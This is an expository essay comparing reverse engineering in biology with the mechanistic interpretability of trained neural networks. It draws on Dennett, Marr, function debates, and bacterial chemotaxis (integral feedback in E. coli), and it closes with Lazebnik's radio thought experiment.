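# Reverse engineering in biology and in the study of trained neural networks

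## What it means to reverse-engineer an organism or a network

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished system does what it does, without having its design. In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) described engineers at Raytheon who want to compete with an electronic widget made by General Electric. They know what the widget does but not how its parts do it, so they buy several, run them, X-ray them, and take them apart. They ask about every piece they find, including why the wires are so heavy, what the extra memory registers are for, and whether the insulation is doubled and, if so, why.

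Biologists are in much the same position, and so are people who study artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI. Nobody wrote down how a bacterium works. People do build neural networks, but an automatic procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that a network's behaviour depends on, and its builders usually cannot say what any one of those numbers is for. Many researchers conclude that, without a design document for either kind of system, one has to work backward from its function (what it does) to its mechanism (the parts, their operations and the arrangement that together produce the behaviour).

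### Dennett's thesis about biology

In the 1994 paper, Dennett claimed that biology is the reverse engineering of natural systems, and that this sets it apart from the other physical sciences. He gave the argument in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (Dennett, 1995). Raytheon's engineers assume that each feature of the widget is there for a reason. They know this is sometimes false, because designers leave dead parts in and overlook shortcuts, but they need the assumption because an engineer who attributes every odd wire to accident will never find out what the wires do. Biologists need it too. After Darwin, they still ask why an organ has one form and not another, but they look for the answer in what natural selection favoured rather than in what God intended. Levin and Dennett (2020), in *How to understand cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas*, again call biology a kind of reverse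 engineering.

The assumption can mislead, as Dennett illustrates with an example from a book on faking antiques. The forger finishes a table, then drills a hole through it in a conspicuous and puzzling place. The buyer reasons that nobody would disfigure a table for nothing, so the hole must have served a purpose in somebody's house, and the table must be genuine. A buyer who assumes that every hole has a reason will find a reason for this one. Critics of adaptive explanation have long accused biologists of doing the same with organisms.

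Dennett also admitted that organisms are harder to reverse-engineer than widgets. Engineers try to avoid side effects by isolating subsystems and giving each a single function. Natural selection has no foresight, so it produces huge numbers of poorly isolated designs. Nearly all of them fail, but occasionally one survives because an unplanned interaction helps. Organisms therefore have parts with several overlapping functions, and some of the parts' most noticeable effects may be by-products. Dennett thought reverse engineering in biology would be humanly impossible without some clean separation in gross anatomy, such as that between the heart and the kidney.

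Reverse engineering is also difficult when a part's purpose was to help with construction. Many of the ribs in Gothic vaults look ornamental, but they stiffened the wooden scaffolding while masons filled in the vault between them. Some passages inside cathedral walls probably let in air to cure the mortar, so asking what they do for the finished building is the wrong question. Neural networks are built by training, and some researchers explain them by that process.

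The strength of Dennett's thesis depends on how reverse engineering is defined. Miłkowski, in *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, starts from an influential definition that Chikofsky and Cross proposed for software in 1990. They defined it as analysing a system to identify its components and their relations, and representing the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. Nearly every science of complicated things fits that definition, and Miłkowski reasonably asks why anyone should care. Dennett defines reverse engineering much more narrowly, as interpreting an artifact through the design considerations that must have governed its making, which presupposes something like a designer.

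An intermediate version worth testing is that knowing what a system does for its user or owner, or for its own survival, should guide the search for how it works. This could be false, since cataloguing the parts and working upward might do better, and Dennett himself expected a good deal from such bottom-up work. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1996), replying to a student puzzled by Dennett's paper, counted top-down and bottom-up work as parts of the same enterprise. He compared them to digging a tunnel under a mountain from both sides, with no certainty of meeting in the middle.

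### What is in a trained network

A neural network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, often "replace anything negative with zero". Under this rule, if a unit has two inputs with weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the unit passes on 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so it passes on 0. The number a unit passes on is called its activation. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

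Training sets the weights. It requires a loss, a single number that is large when the network's output is bad. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the usual course for language models. In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The standard loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: about 0.7 when *p* is one half, about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training program then works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

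*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the size of the step. Repeating this procedure, called gradient descent, many times makes the predictions good. Many models then go through fine-tuning, in which a second network, trained to stand in for human reviewers, scores the model's answers, and the scores drive further changes to the weights.

Programmers design part of a neural network, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that nobody designed it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list what programmers ordinarily fix in advance: the number of layers, the number of units in each, which units connect to which, the rule each unit applies, the loss and the learning algorithm. But nobody specifies the structure that training then produces within these constraints.

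The difficulty of understanding a program that has adjusted itself is older than deep learning. At IBM in the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a program that improved its own play at checkers. As Dennett retells it, the program scored moves with a formula of sixteen terms drawn from a pool of thirty-eight, swapping terms and adjusting their coefficients as it went along. Even with only sixteen terms, the version that beat the champion Robert Nealey in 1962 contained parts that Samuel could not understand.

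### The same thesis about networks

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the study of language models to reverse-engineering software. A programmer writes source code with meaningful names and a visible structure, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that a computer can run but people find hard to read. People can, slowly, recover something like the source from the binary. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to do the same for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah, a member of the group, and note that a workshop's definition from 2024 still used the reverse-engineering wording, although many researchers now call any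 inspection of a network's insides "mechanistic".

The group began with models far simpler than any in practical use. These models had at most two layers, all of them attention layers, whose components (attention heads) move information from one token's position to another's. GPT-3, a large model of the time, has 96 layers and alternates attention with layers of another type. A transformer with no layers is the product of two matrices, *W*<sub>U</sub>*W*<sub>E</sub>. *W*<sub>E</sub> turns each token into a list of numbers, and *W*<sub>U</sub> turns that list into scores for the next token. Their product is a table with one score for each pair of tokens, which can at best record how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". One attention layer adds patterns with a gap, in which a token A somewhere earlier in the text makes token C more likely after token B.

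With two layers, heads can act in combination, and some become what Elhage and colleagues called induction heads. Given the sequence A B A B A, these heads locate an earlier A, pick out the token that followed it, B, and raise its score. The group recovered this readable algorithm from raw numbers, but they had much less success with the layers they left out, which they called a major weakness of the work.

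The comparison with software is also imperfect, because a network, unlike a binary, never had source code to recover. Nelson Elhage writes on the blog *Made of Bugs* that anyone can trace a model's execution step by step and see every weight and activation. He says researchers want algorithms and names that help people predict what the model will do. Nothing guarantees that a short algorithm like this exists for a given network.

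The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that once AI systems are complex enough, researchers do best to study them as they would study organisms. They object to the habit of applying single tools to single decisions. LIME, a popular tool, fits a simple linear model around one output to show which features of the input mattered, but it does not show how the whole network is organised or what it will do in a new situation. Kästner and Crook recommend procedures from the life sciences. In decomposition, researchers break a behaviour into sub-functions; in localisation, they assign each sub-function to some part of the system; and in recomposition, they rebuild the system, or a piece of it, from the resulting account.

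In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) makes the same recommendation for explainable AI (XAI), drawing on the "new mechanists" in the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. These philosophers explain a phenomenon by its entities, which are parts with properties such as location and structure, and by the activities through which those parts produce change.

Rabiza argues in part that because biology inspired neural networks, there is no principled reason why a method that served neuroscience should fail on them. This argument is weak, because the origin of an idea is little evidence of what training leaves inside a particular network. Kästner and Crook make the better argument that trained components have specialised roles the programmers did not usually anticipate, so anyone who wants to know those roles has to find them by experiment, as a physiologist would. Their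 main evidence is a single study of the first five layers of an image network, which shows that the procedures can work but not how widely they apply.

### From function to mechanism, and from structure to function

"Reverse engineering" covers two inferences that run in opposite directions. The philosopher of biology Paul Griffiths discussed them as "adaptive thinking" and "reverse engineering" (Griffiths (1996), in *The historical turn in the study of adaptation*), and Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, define both. In adaptive thinking, a biologist starts from a problem that the organism faces and infers the solution. For example, a bat has to find insects in the dark, so it ought to have some means of detecting them, and the biologist looks for it. In reverse engineering, in this narrower sense, the biologist starts from a known structure and infers the problem that it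 solved. Engineers studying a rival's product do both, so it is less confusing to name each inference by its direction, either from function to mechanism or from structure to function.

Working out what a structure does can take a very long time. Microscopists first saw sperm in 1678. Griffiths recounts in *In what sense does 'nothing make sense except in the light of evolution'?* that for more than a century afterwards, the idea that sperm had a part in reproduction competed with the ideas that they were parasites or products of decay.

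Sterelny and Griffiths describe when the inference is safe. Vultures have broad wings that carry little weight for their area, so weak rising air can hold the birds up. Soaring is central to how vultures live, and the wings play no other critical role that might explain their shape. The inference is less safe for the growth of the human brain. Biologists have variously attributed it to hands freed by an upright stance, a period of foraging in shallow water, the removal of a limit on cooling, and the demands of keeping track of allies, and the brain's size alone is not enough to choose among these explanations.

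Researchers also study networks in both directions. A researcher who knows that a model continues repeated sequences and looks for the attention heads responsible is going from function to mechanism. Others go from structure to function, as when they find a unit that responds to curves and ask what the network uses it for. They may find, as with brain size, that several explanations fit.

### Two senses of "function"

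"Function" is ambiguous, as Griffiths shows with the short DNA sequence TATAAA. The sequence has the causal function of binding transcription factors (proteins that regulate genes) if it binds them in the organism in which it occurs. It has the selected function of binding them if it evolved by natural selection because it bound them in the organism's ancestors. The causal sense goes back to Robert Cummins, who in 1975 analysed a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the whole. Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan developed the historical sense, in which a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there.

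What a part does now is often what it was selected for. The heart, for example, pumps blood and evolved because it did so. Sterelny and Griffiths give cases where the two differ. The redness of blood contributes to blushing but was not selected for that effect. A polar bear's coat in a zoo still has the selected function of camouflage, even though it doesn't hide the bear against grey concrete.

Both senses of function also apply to networks. An induction head's causal function is to help the model continue a repeated sequence, regardless of how the head arose. For the historical sense, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss during training. Weights that came to close brackets in computer code would then keep that function even if the model's owners used it only to answer medical questions, much like the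 bear in the zoo.

Training only loosely resembles natural selection, though. Dennett stresses that natural selection can correct things only by keeping some variants and discarding others. Gradient descent instead alters a single network in place. Later training can also change what a model is for. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy.

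Millikan objects to relying on causal functions alone. Kangaroos digest grass, and they also burn in bushfires. Both are causal processes with parts that contribute to an outcome, yet physiologists study only the digestion, and Millikan holds that the history of selection makes this the right choice. Griffiths answers that physiologists and molecular biologists routinely identify functions by experiment without collecting evidence about past selection. Griffiths instead picks out the relevant capacities by their bearing on the organism's evolutionary future.

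A network has no evolutionary future of this kind, so its investigators have to choose the capacity themselves, usually a behaviour they care about. For most purposes it is enough to use "function" in the causal sense, to mean what a part or system does that matters to the whole. When the part's history matters, it is clearer to say what the part "was selected for" or "was trained to do".

### Marr's three levels

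The neuroscientist David Marr, first with Tomaso Poggio in 1976 and later alone, argued that a full account of an information-processing system describes it at three levels. The computational level describes what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

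Marr used the example of a cash register, which adds prices. Addition is the right operation because the bill should not depend on the order in which goods are rung up. One machine may add decimal digits and carry, another may work in binary, and either could run on gears or transistors.

Understanding a system at one level is not enough to understand it at the others. IBM's 7090 computer was a transistor version of the 709, and Miłkowski points out that every program for one ran on the other with the same routines, although the machines differed in speed and in how they broke down. An engineer could know all the electronics of the 7090 and still not know what program it was running.

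A reader given only a list of a network's weights is in a similar position. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that before mechanistic interpretability had a name, language researchers who spoke of "mechanisms" inside networks meant the algorithm, in Marr's sense. In Marr's terms, working from function to mechanism means starting at the top level. Dennett counted Marr among those who had long considered reverse engineering the right way to do cognitive science.

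Marr's levels are three descriptions of one system, while mechanists use "levels" to mean parts inside parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the example of a neuron firing. This is a simple step in an account of a brain circuit, but someone who studies cells sees it as a mechanism of channels opening and closing. They argue that no single way of dividing a network into parts is the correct one, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

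### Four tests of understanding

Someone who claims to understand a system should be able to use that understanding, and the most practical test is whether they can find a fault and repair it without breaking anything else. A successful repair is only limited evidence of understanding, because a technician can fix a television by swapping circuit boards until the picture comes back and learn little about how it works. Failure is more informative, particularly when the investigator has a complete parts list and still cannot locate the fault.

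A harder test of an explanation is to use it to build a replacement for the part it explains. Miłkowski cites the philosopher Fred Dretske's claim that if you can't make something, you don't know how it works, but treats this only as a negative test. Building a working replacement doesn't prove that the explanation is right, because the replacement may produce the same outputs from the same inputs in a different way. In the case that impressed Kästner and Crook, one of the researchers set the weights of a group of curve-detecting units by hand, following the structure the team believed it had found, and got responses very similar to those of the trained network. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

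Prediction under intervention means saying in advance what will happen when someone alters a part or supplies a new kind of input. Williams and colleagues regard support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations. For example, a written label stuck on an apple made the image model CLIP classify the apple as whatever was written on the label. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this failure. But researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and anyone who knew this could have predicted the failure.

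The last test is to give descriptions of the system at each of Marr's levels that fit together: what it computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how its parts carry out that algorithm. A statistical summary of past behaviour can predict a system's outputs quite well and still fail this test, because it can leave the algorithm unknown. An exact record of every part and connection also fails if nobody can tell from it what the system computes.

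## Bacterial chemotaxis: a control principle that identified the mechanism

Chemotaxis is the movement of cells towards some chemicals and away from others. Research on chemotaxis in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is biology's best-known success in reasoning from function to mechanism. By the mid-1990s, biochemists had characterised the proteins involved and knew much about how they interact, but more than one account of how the proteins worked together fitted those facts. Researchers chose between the accounts by asking what the system has to achieve and how reliably.

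### How *E. coli* steers

*E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs at about 20 micrometres per second. Each run ends in a tumble, which briefly interrupts swimming and leaves the cell facing a new, random direction. Without a stimulus, the cell tumbles about once every two seconds. It can delay the next tumble but cannot choose the direction that follows. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate rises, the cell tumbles less often, so runs towards the source last longer than runs away from it.

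This works only if the cell responds to changes in concentration. A bacterium that stopped tumbling for as long as attractant was present would swim straight through a rich patch, and it could not respond if conditions improved further. After a lasting rise in attractant, the tumbling rate drops at once and then climbs back to its old level over several minutes. Biologists call this return "adaptation" (unrelated to evolution here), and call it exact or perfect if the rate comes back to the same value.

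Mutants show that adaptation matters more for chemotaxis than the tumbling rate does. Bacteria without the enzymes CheR and CheB adapt only partially and are bad at climbing gradients, although they tumble at a nearly normal rate. Mutants that adapt normally navigate about as well as ordinary cells, even if they tumble unusually often or rarely.

Receptors in the cell membrane form complexes with two proteins, CheA and CheW, and each complex switches between an active and an inactive state. In the active state, CheA attaches phosphate to a messenger protein, CheY, which travels to the motors and causes a tumble. CheZ removes the phosphate. Attractant makes a complex less likely to be active, while methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptors, make it more likely to be active. CheR adds these tags and CheB removes them. Extra methyl groups can therefore cancel the effect of the attractant,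 but biochemists did not know why the cancellation should be exact.

### Fine-tuned and robust adaptation

A toy model with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Let *A* be the share of active receptors, *m* the average number of methyl groups per receptor, and *c* the attractant level. Suppose that *A* = (*m* − *c*)/4. With two methyl groups and no attractant, *A* is 0.5. If *c* jumps to 1, *A* falls to 0.25, and it returns to 0.5 only if *m* rises to exactly 3.

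Earlier models got this result by letting the enzymes' rates depend on the attractant, but they adapted only if their constants were finely tuned to one another. Suppose CheB removes methyl groups at a rate *km*, with *k* = 0.4 per minute, while CheR adds them at a rate of 0.8 without attractant and 1.2 with it. Then *m* settles at 0.8/0.4 = 2 without attractant and 1.2/0.4 = 3 with it, and *A* is 0.5 both times. But in a cell with twice as much CheB, *k* is 0.8, and *m* settles at 1 and 1.5. *A* is then 0.25 without attractant and 0.125 with it, so the cell never returns to the tumbling rate it had before the attractant arrived.

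Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a model that needs no such tuning. They assumed that CheR always works at full capacity. This is plausible because a cell has only a couple of hundred CheR molecules and thousands of receptors for them to work on, so the rate of adding methyl groups is a constant, *V*. They also assumed that CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors, so the rate of removal depends on *A*. In its simplest form, the model is

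d*m*/d*t* = *V* − *kA*

At steady state, *m* is constant, so *V* − *kA* = 0 and *A* = *V*/*k*, which does not depend on the attractant level.

With *V* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.4, resting activity is 0.5. When *c* jumps from 0 to 1, *A* drops to 0.25 as before, removal slows to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and *m* starts to rise by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per minute. After about seven minutes *m* is 2.5 and *A* is 0.375. After half an hour *A* is 0.49, and it settles at 0.5, when *m* reaches 3. Doubling CheB now does much less harm, because although resting activity falls to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, it is the same before and after the attractant arrives.

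Barkai and Leibler's own equation allows CheB to become saturated too. It replaces *kA* with *V*<sub>B</sub>*A*/(*K* + *A*), where *V*<sub>B</sub> is CheB's maximum rate and *K* is the activity at which it reaches half that rate. If *V* is smaller than *V*<sub>B</sub>, resting activity is *KV*/(*V*<sub>B</sub> − *V*), which again does not depend on the attractant.

Barkai and Leibler also simulated the network in more detail, with nine rate constants and three protein concentrations, and compared 6,157 altered versions of it. When they randomly doubled or halved every parameter, more than 80 per cent of the resulting systems still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. The time the systems took to adapt varied a great deal, so the precision of adaptation was robust but not every property of the network was. This fitted a 1976 observation that genetically identical bacteria all adapt,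 though they differ in how often they tumble and how long they take to adapt. Barkai and Leibler suggested that the cells differ because the amount of a protein as scarce as CheR varies by chance from cell to cell.

### Changing the protein levels in living cells

Uri Alon, Michael Surette, Barkai and Leibler published an experimental test in 1999. They deleted the gene for CheR and put it back on a small loop of DNA where they could adjust its activity, which let them vary the amount of the protein about a hundredfold. They then filmed swimming cells, added a large dose of aspartate, and measured the tumbling rate until it settled. They calculated precision as the steady tumbling rate without aspartate divided by the steady rate with it, so 1 means exact adaptation.

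As CheR went from 0.4 to 6 times its normal level, the time to adapt fell from 23 minutes to about one, and the resting tumbling rate roughly tripled. Precision stayed at 1 within experimental error, even at about fifty times the normal level. The team altered other proteins too, with these results:

| Change | Level (normal = 1) | Tumbles per second at rest | Minutes to adapt | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
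| None | 1 | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| Less CheB | 0.4 | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| More CheB | 12 | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| No CheZ | 0 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 ± 0.14 |
| More of six proteins at once | 5 | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |
| CheB that CheA cannot phosphorylate | about 1 | 0.74 | 9 | 0.90 ± 0.13 |

The last row matters most for the mechanism. CheA attaches phosphate to CheB as well as to CheY, and the phosphate makes CheB work faster. Many biologists had thought that this feedback loop produced exact adaptation, but cells without the loop still adapted. Barkai and Leibler's model does not need the loop, because the feedback that produces exact adaptation in the model comes from CheB acting only on active receptors.

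"Exact" here means to within about 10 per cent, averaged over hundreds of cells. An earlier experiment with a different amino acid, in a different solution, had found a lower tumbling rate after adaptation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be very rare in cells and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough. Near-perfect adaptation would still count against the finely tuned models, because under them we would expect large errors when protein levels change twelvefold.

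### Integral feedback

The year after Alon's experiment, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that Barkai and Leibler had described something control engineers already knew. Write *A*\* for the resting activity *V*/*k*. The equation for methylation then becomes d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*A*\* − *A*), and so

*m*(*t*) = *m*(0) + *k* ∫ (*A*\* − *A*) d*t*

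The methylation level is a running total of how far activity has been below its resting value, and for how long. Engineers call this integral feedback. A car's cruise control uses it on hills. It keeps adding throttle as long as the car is too slow, then holds the extra throttle once the car is back at the set speed.

Yi and colleagues also argued that perfect adaptation can be robust only if the system has integral feedback in some form. In the toy example, *A* is 0.5 after the cell adapts to the attractant, as it was before, but *m* has risen from 2 to 3. Something in the cell has to hold this new value even though the activity driving it is the same as before. Only a quantity that stops changing when activity is at its set point, whatever the quantity's own value, can do this, and such a quantity is an integrator.

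In *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, Xiao and Doyle state the claim for a large class of systems, but not for all. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* points out that some networks adapt through an incoherent feed-forward loop instead, in which a signal affects the output by two routes with opposite effects. How far this counts against Yi and colleagues depends on which disturbances the adaptation has to withstand.

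Even where the theorem holds, it gives the form of the mechanism but not which molecules implement it. Green (2015), in *Can biological complexity be reverse engineered?*, calls the general difficulty synchronic underdetermination, meaning that different low-level processes can produce the same capacity and one process can contribute to several capacities. In *E. coli*, decades of biochemistry had already singled out methylation as the likely candidate.

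Biochemists found the parts, Barkai and Leibler used the requirement of robustness to choose between ways of connecting them, and control theory later explained why their choice worked. Engineers therefore did not deduce the mechanism from its function alone. Working from function to mechanism still succeeded, because a requirement on the whole system picked out a specific molecular detail, CheB's preference for active receptors, and counted against the loop that many biologists had favoured.

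Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019) have since used the principle to build a synthetic integral controller in living bacteria, described in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*. This meets the demand that someone who understands a thing should be able to make one, but it tests the principle rather than the particular account of chemotaxis.

### Csete and Doyle's programme

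In 2002, John Doyle, a control theorist and one of Yi's co-authors, made a much broader case with the physician Marie Csete in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*. They argued that organisms and advanced technology have come to be organised in similar ways because both must keep working under uncertain conditions.

Csete and Doyle's main example is the Boeing 777, which has about 150,000 subsystems and a thousand computers. With nearly all of these removed, the aircraft would have roughly the same lift and cruising speed in a wind tunnel and would be unsafe only in real weather. *E. coli* has about 4,000 genes, and biologists had classified fewer than 300 of them as essential, meaning that a cell missing even one of them dies in the laboratory. Csete and Doyle infer that most of the others are probably there for control and robustness. If they are right, an experimenter who disables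 a part under mild conditions and sees no effect has learned little about what the part does.

Csete and Doyle also doubt that a complete list of parts would be enough. It is easy to list every brick, motor and sensor in a Lego robot that avoids obstacles, but understanding the robot requires knowing the rules by which the parts connect and exchange signals. Csete and Doyle call these rules protocols. An engineer could rebuild the robot with different parts and keep what matters about it. Integral feedback is a protocol in this sense.

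Feedback also has a price. Let *S*(ω) be the factor by which a system multiplies a disturbance that comes and goes at frequency ω. It is below 1, and its logarithm is negative, where the system damps the disturbance. For a simple integral controller,

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> log *S*(ω) dω = 0

so any damping at some frequencies must come with amplification at others. Tighter control of slow changes makes the system overreact to some faster ones. Csete and Doyle treat this as a law that binds cells as well as aircraft. The mathematics is secure for the systems it covers, but they only presume that such trade-offs have shaped evolution, and they report no measurement of this one in a bacterium.

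### Traits that nobody selected

Critics had attacked design reasoning in biology long before this. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used the example of St Mark's in Venice, where mosaics cover the tapering triangular surfaces between the rounded arches that support the dome. They argued that these surfaces are an unavoidable result of putting a dome on arches and that artists merely made use of them, though the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin accused evolutionary biologists of cutting organisms into traits, inventing a purpose for each, and replacing it with another whenever the first one failed. The tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*, for example, could have become small as a side effect of the growth of the head and hind legs, even though the animal may well have used them for something.

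Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that builders had other ways of filling those corners, so whoever chose smooth surfaces may well have had mosaics in mind. He also argued that showing that a trait is a by-product requires working out what the rest of the design achieves and what alternatives were available, which is itself reasoning about design. His second point is good, but a plausible story about a trait's purpose can still be false, as with the antique forger's hole.

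Alon's team allowed that exact adaptation in *E. coli* might be a side effect of some other critical feature, such as the system's ability to amplify weak signals. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* likewise treats it as a consequence of how the cell compares concentrations over time. If that is right, selection never favoured exact adaptation for its own sake. But CheB would still act only on active receptors and methylation would still keep the running total, so the argument for the mechanism requires "function" only in the causal sense.

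Green, Levy and Bechtel argue in *Design sans adaptation* (2014) that biologists use optimality models and other engineering-inspired design methods to find principles behind the way living organisms are organised today, and that this work is tangential to the study of how the organisms evolved. Research on chemotaxis supports their view. The decisive evidence for a robust mechanism was that present-day cells adapt precisely even when their protein levels differ widely, which Alon's team could measure without knowing anything about the cells' ancestors. That evidence did not depend on Barkai and Leibler's suggestion that a robust mechanism would help bacteria tolerate genetic variation, which sounds like a claim about evolution.

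### Organisms are not machines

The philosopher Daniel Nicholson objects to comparing organisms with engineered systems at all. In *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013), he argues that a machine serves its maker or user, whereas an organism acts to keep itself in existence. An organism's parts also produce and repair one another. An organism that stops working soon ceases to exist, unlike a thermostat, which is still a thermostat when it is switched off.

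The parts of a machine determine the size and shape of the whole. Nicholson cites experiments from the 1940s on newt embryos to show that this is not always true of organisms. Embryos with extra sets of chromosomes have larger cells, but the kidney duct was the same size in all the embryos. A cross-section of the duct contained five to eight cells in embryos with one set of chromosomes, three to five in those with the normal two, and one to three in those with five. The cells' own properties would not explain why a single cell bent into a ring to make a duct of the right width.

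Nicholson thinks biologists learn so much by treating parts of an organism as machines because a part, taken by itself, does resemble one. It depends on something else for its construction and upkeep, and it serves the ends of a larger system. Adaptation in chemotaxis is such a part, so an engineering analysis of it is legitimate on his account. His objection applies to extending the analysis to whole organisms, as Csete and Doyle hope to do. Bich and Bechtel (2022), in *Control Mechanisms*, take a position between the two. They accept that organisms act as integrated wholes to maintain themselves, and they try to explain that integration by mechanisms that control other mechanisms.

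How cleanly a part separates from the rest of the organism is an empirical question. Barkai and Leibler ignored the differences among receptor types and the rest of the cell's activity, and their predictions held up. Such simplifications do not always work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Systems and Synthetic Biology* notes that detailed study of molecular pathways has revealed many links between processes that biologists had assigned to separate mechanisms.

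### Why the case was favourable

Exact adaptation is unusually convenient to study because an experimenter can express it as the ratio of two tumbling rates and measure it in an afternoon. Chemotaxis as a whole is harder to study in this way. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State Behavior* finds that a bacterium should both climb a gradient in the short run and gather at the peak in the long run, but that the best response for one is bad for the other. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, add that integral feedback guarantees a return to the resting state but leaves open how other properties, such as the speed of adaptation, affect navigation. If researchers had started from "finding food" instead of exact adaptation, they would have learned much less about the mechanism from the function.

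Yi and colleagues could also apply a result from engineering to the cell. Engineers had long since proved what a controller must contain to cancel a lasting disturbance. Biologists seldom have a theorem that lets them infer what must be inside a system from what it does.

Finally, *E. coli* has few chemotaxis proteins, and experimenters can delete the gene for any of them and put it back at a chosen level of expression. *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) reports that most bacteria have several versions of these proteins, connected in more complex pathways. One such bacterium is *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, which also adapts exactly. Its adaptation was not enough to tell rival models apart, so researchers have also had to examine the shape of the brief response that precedes it.

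## The radio and the microprocessor: biology's methods tried on known machines

Researchers call an independently known, correct account of a system its ground truth. Biologists almost never have one. For example, there is no designer's drawing of *E. coli* to check the account of chemotaxis against. Because human-made machines do have a ground truth, two well-known papers are about how biologists' ordinary methods would perform on a machine. In 2002 the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined his colleagues at work on a broken radio. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording published the results of real experiments on a simulated microprocessor.

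### Lazebnik's radio

Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. About 10,000 papers on it appeared each year, yet the more facts the field gathered, the less anyone seemed to understand. This was true even for a single protein. After 23,000 publications on p53, which suppresses tumours, its function was more of a mystery than before. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Lazebnik looked for the cause of this confusion in the way biologists work. A school mathematics teacher had once recommended testing any approach on a problem with a known solution, so Lazebnik chose a broken transistor radio that his wife had brought from Russia. It had about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway, and it also turned one kind of signal into another.

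The biologists in the story know only that the box should play music. They obtain a large supply of identical working radios, learn to open them, and sort the parts by shape, colour and size. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot radios with metal particles and examine the ones that stop playing. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss silences the radio. The wire leads to a long extendable metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. Another student then finds radios that play without that object but need one made of graphite, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone finds a switch that determines which object the radio needs. Readers who know old radios will probably recognise two aerials for different wavebands, but the experiments would not lead the biologists to the idea of a waveband.

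The biologists end up with a list of all the parts and connections and the effect of removing each part. Sometimes this is enough for a repair. If a part that is red in working radios is black in the broken one and smells of burnt paint, they can replace it. Lazebnik thought drug companies that asked biologists for "targets" were hoping for diseases of this kind. But his radio also had tunable components, and a radio can fall silent because several of these are out of adjustment. They look normal and are connected correctly, so the biologists can't find the fault from their list. Cells also have tunable properties, such as the amount of CheB in a bacterium, which a chart of protein interactions does not include.

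An engineer or a trained repairman could fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributed this advantage over biologists to language. Biologists' diagrams tend to put a favourite protein in the middle and join it to everything else with arrows, and the accompanying text avoids clear predictions. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the quantities that matter, such as a capacitor's capacitance, but leaves out its colour. Engineers can therefore recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it will do. Lazebnik wanted biologists to learn a similarly formal, quantitative language, partly because it would tell them what to measure. For example, when a measured reaction rate differed from the calculated one, biochemists knew to look for a missing enzyme.

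Barkai and Leibler's equation for methylation is a good example of what Lazebnik was asking for. But his diagnosis doesn't distinguish a notation from the knowledge needed to interpret it. An engineer who reads a circuit diagram already knows what amplifiers are for and that a radio has to select one station among many. Biologists who knew only that the box plays music could learn the symbols and still not understand how it works.

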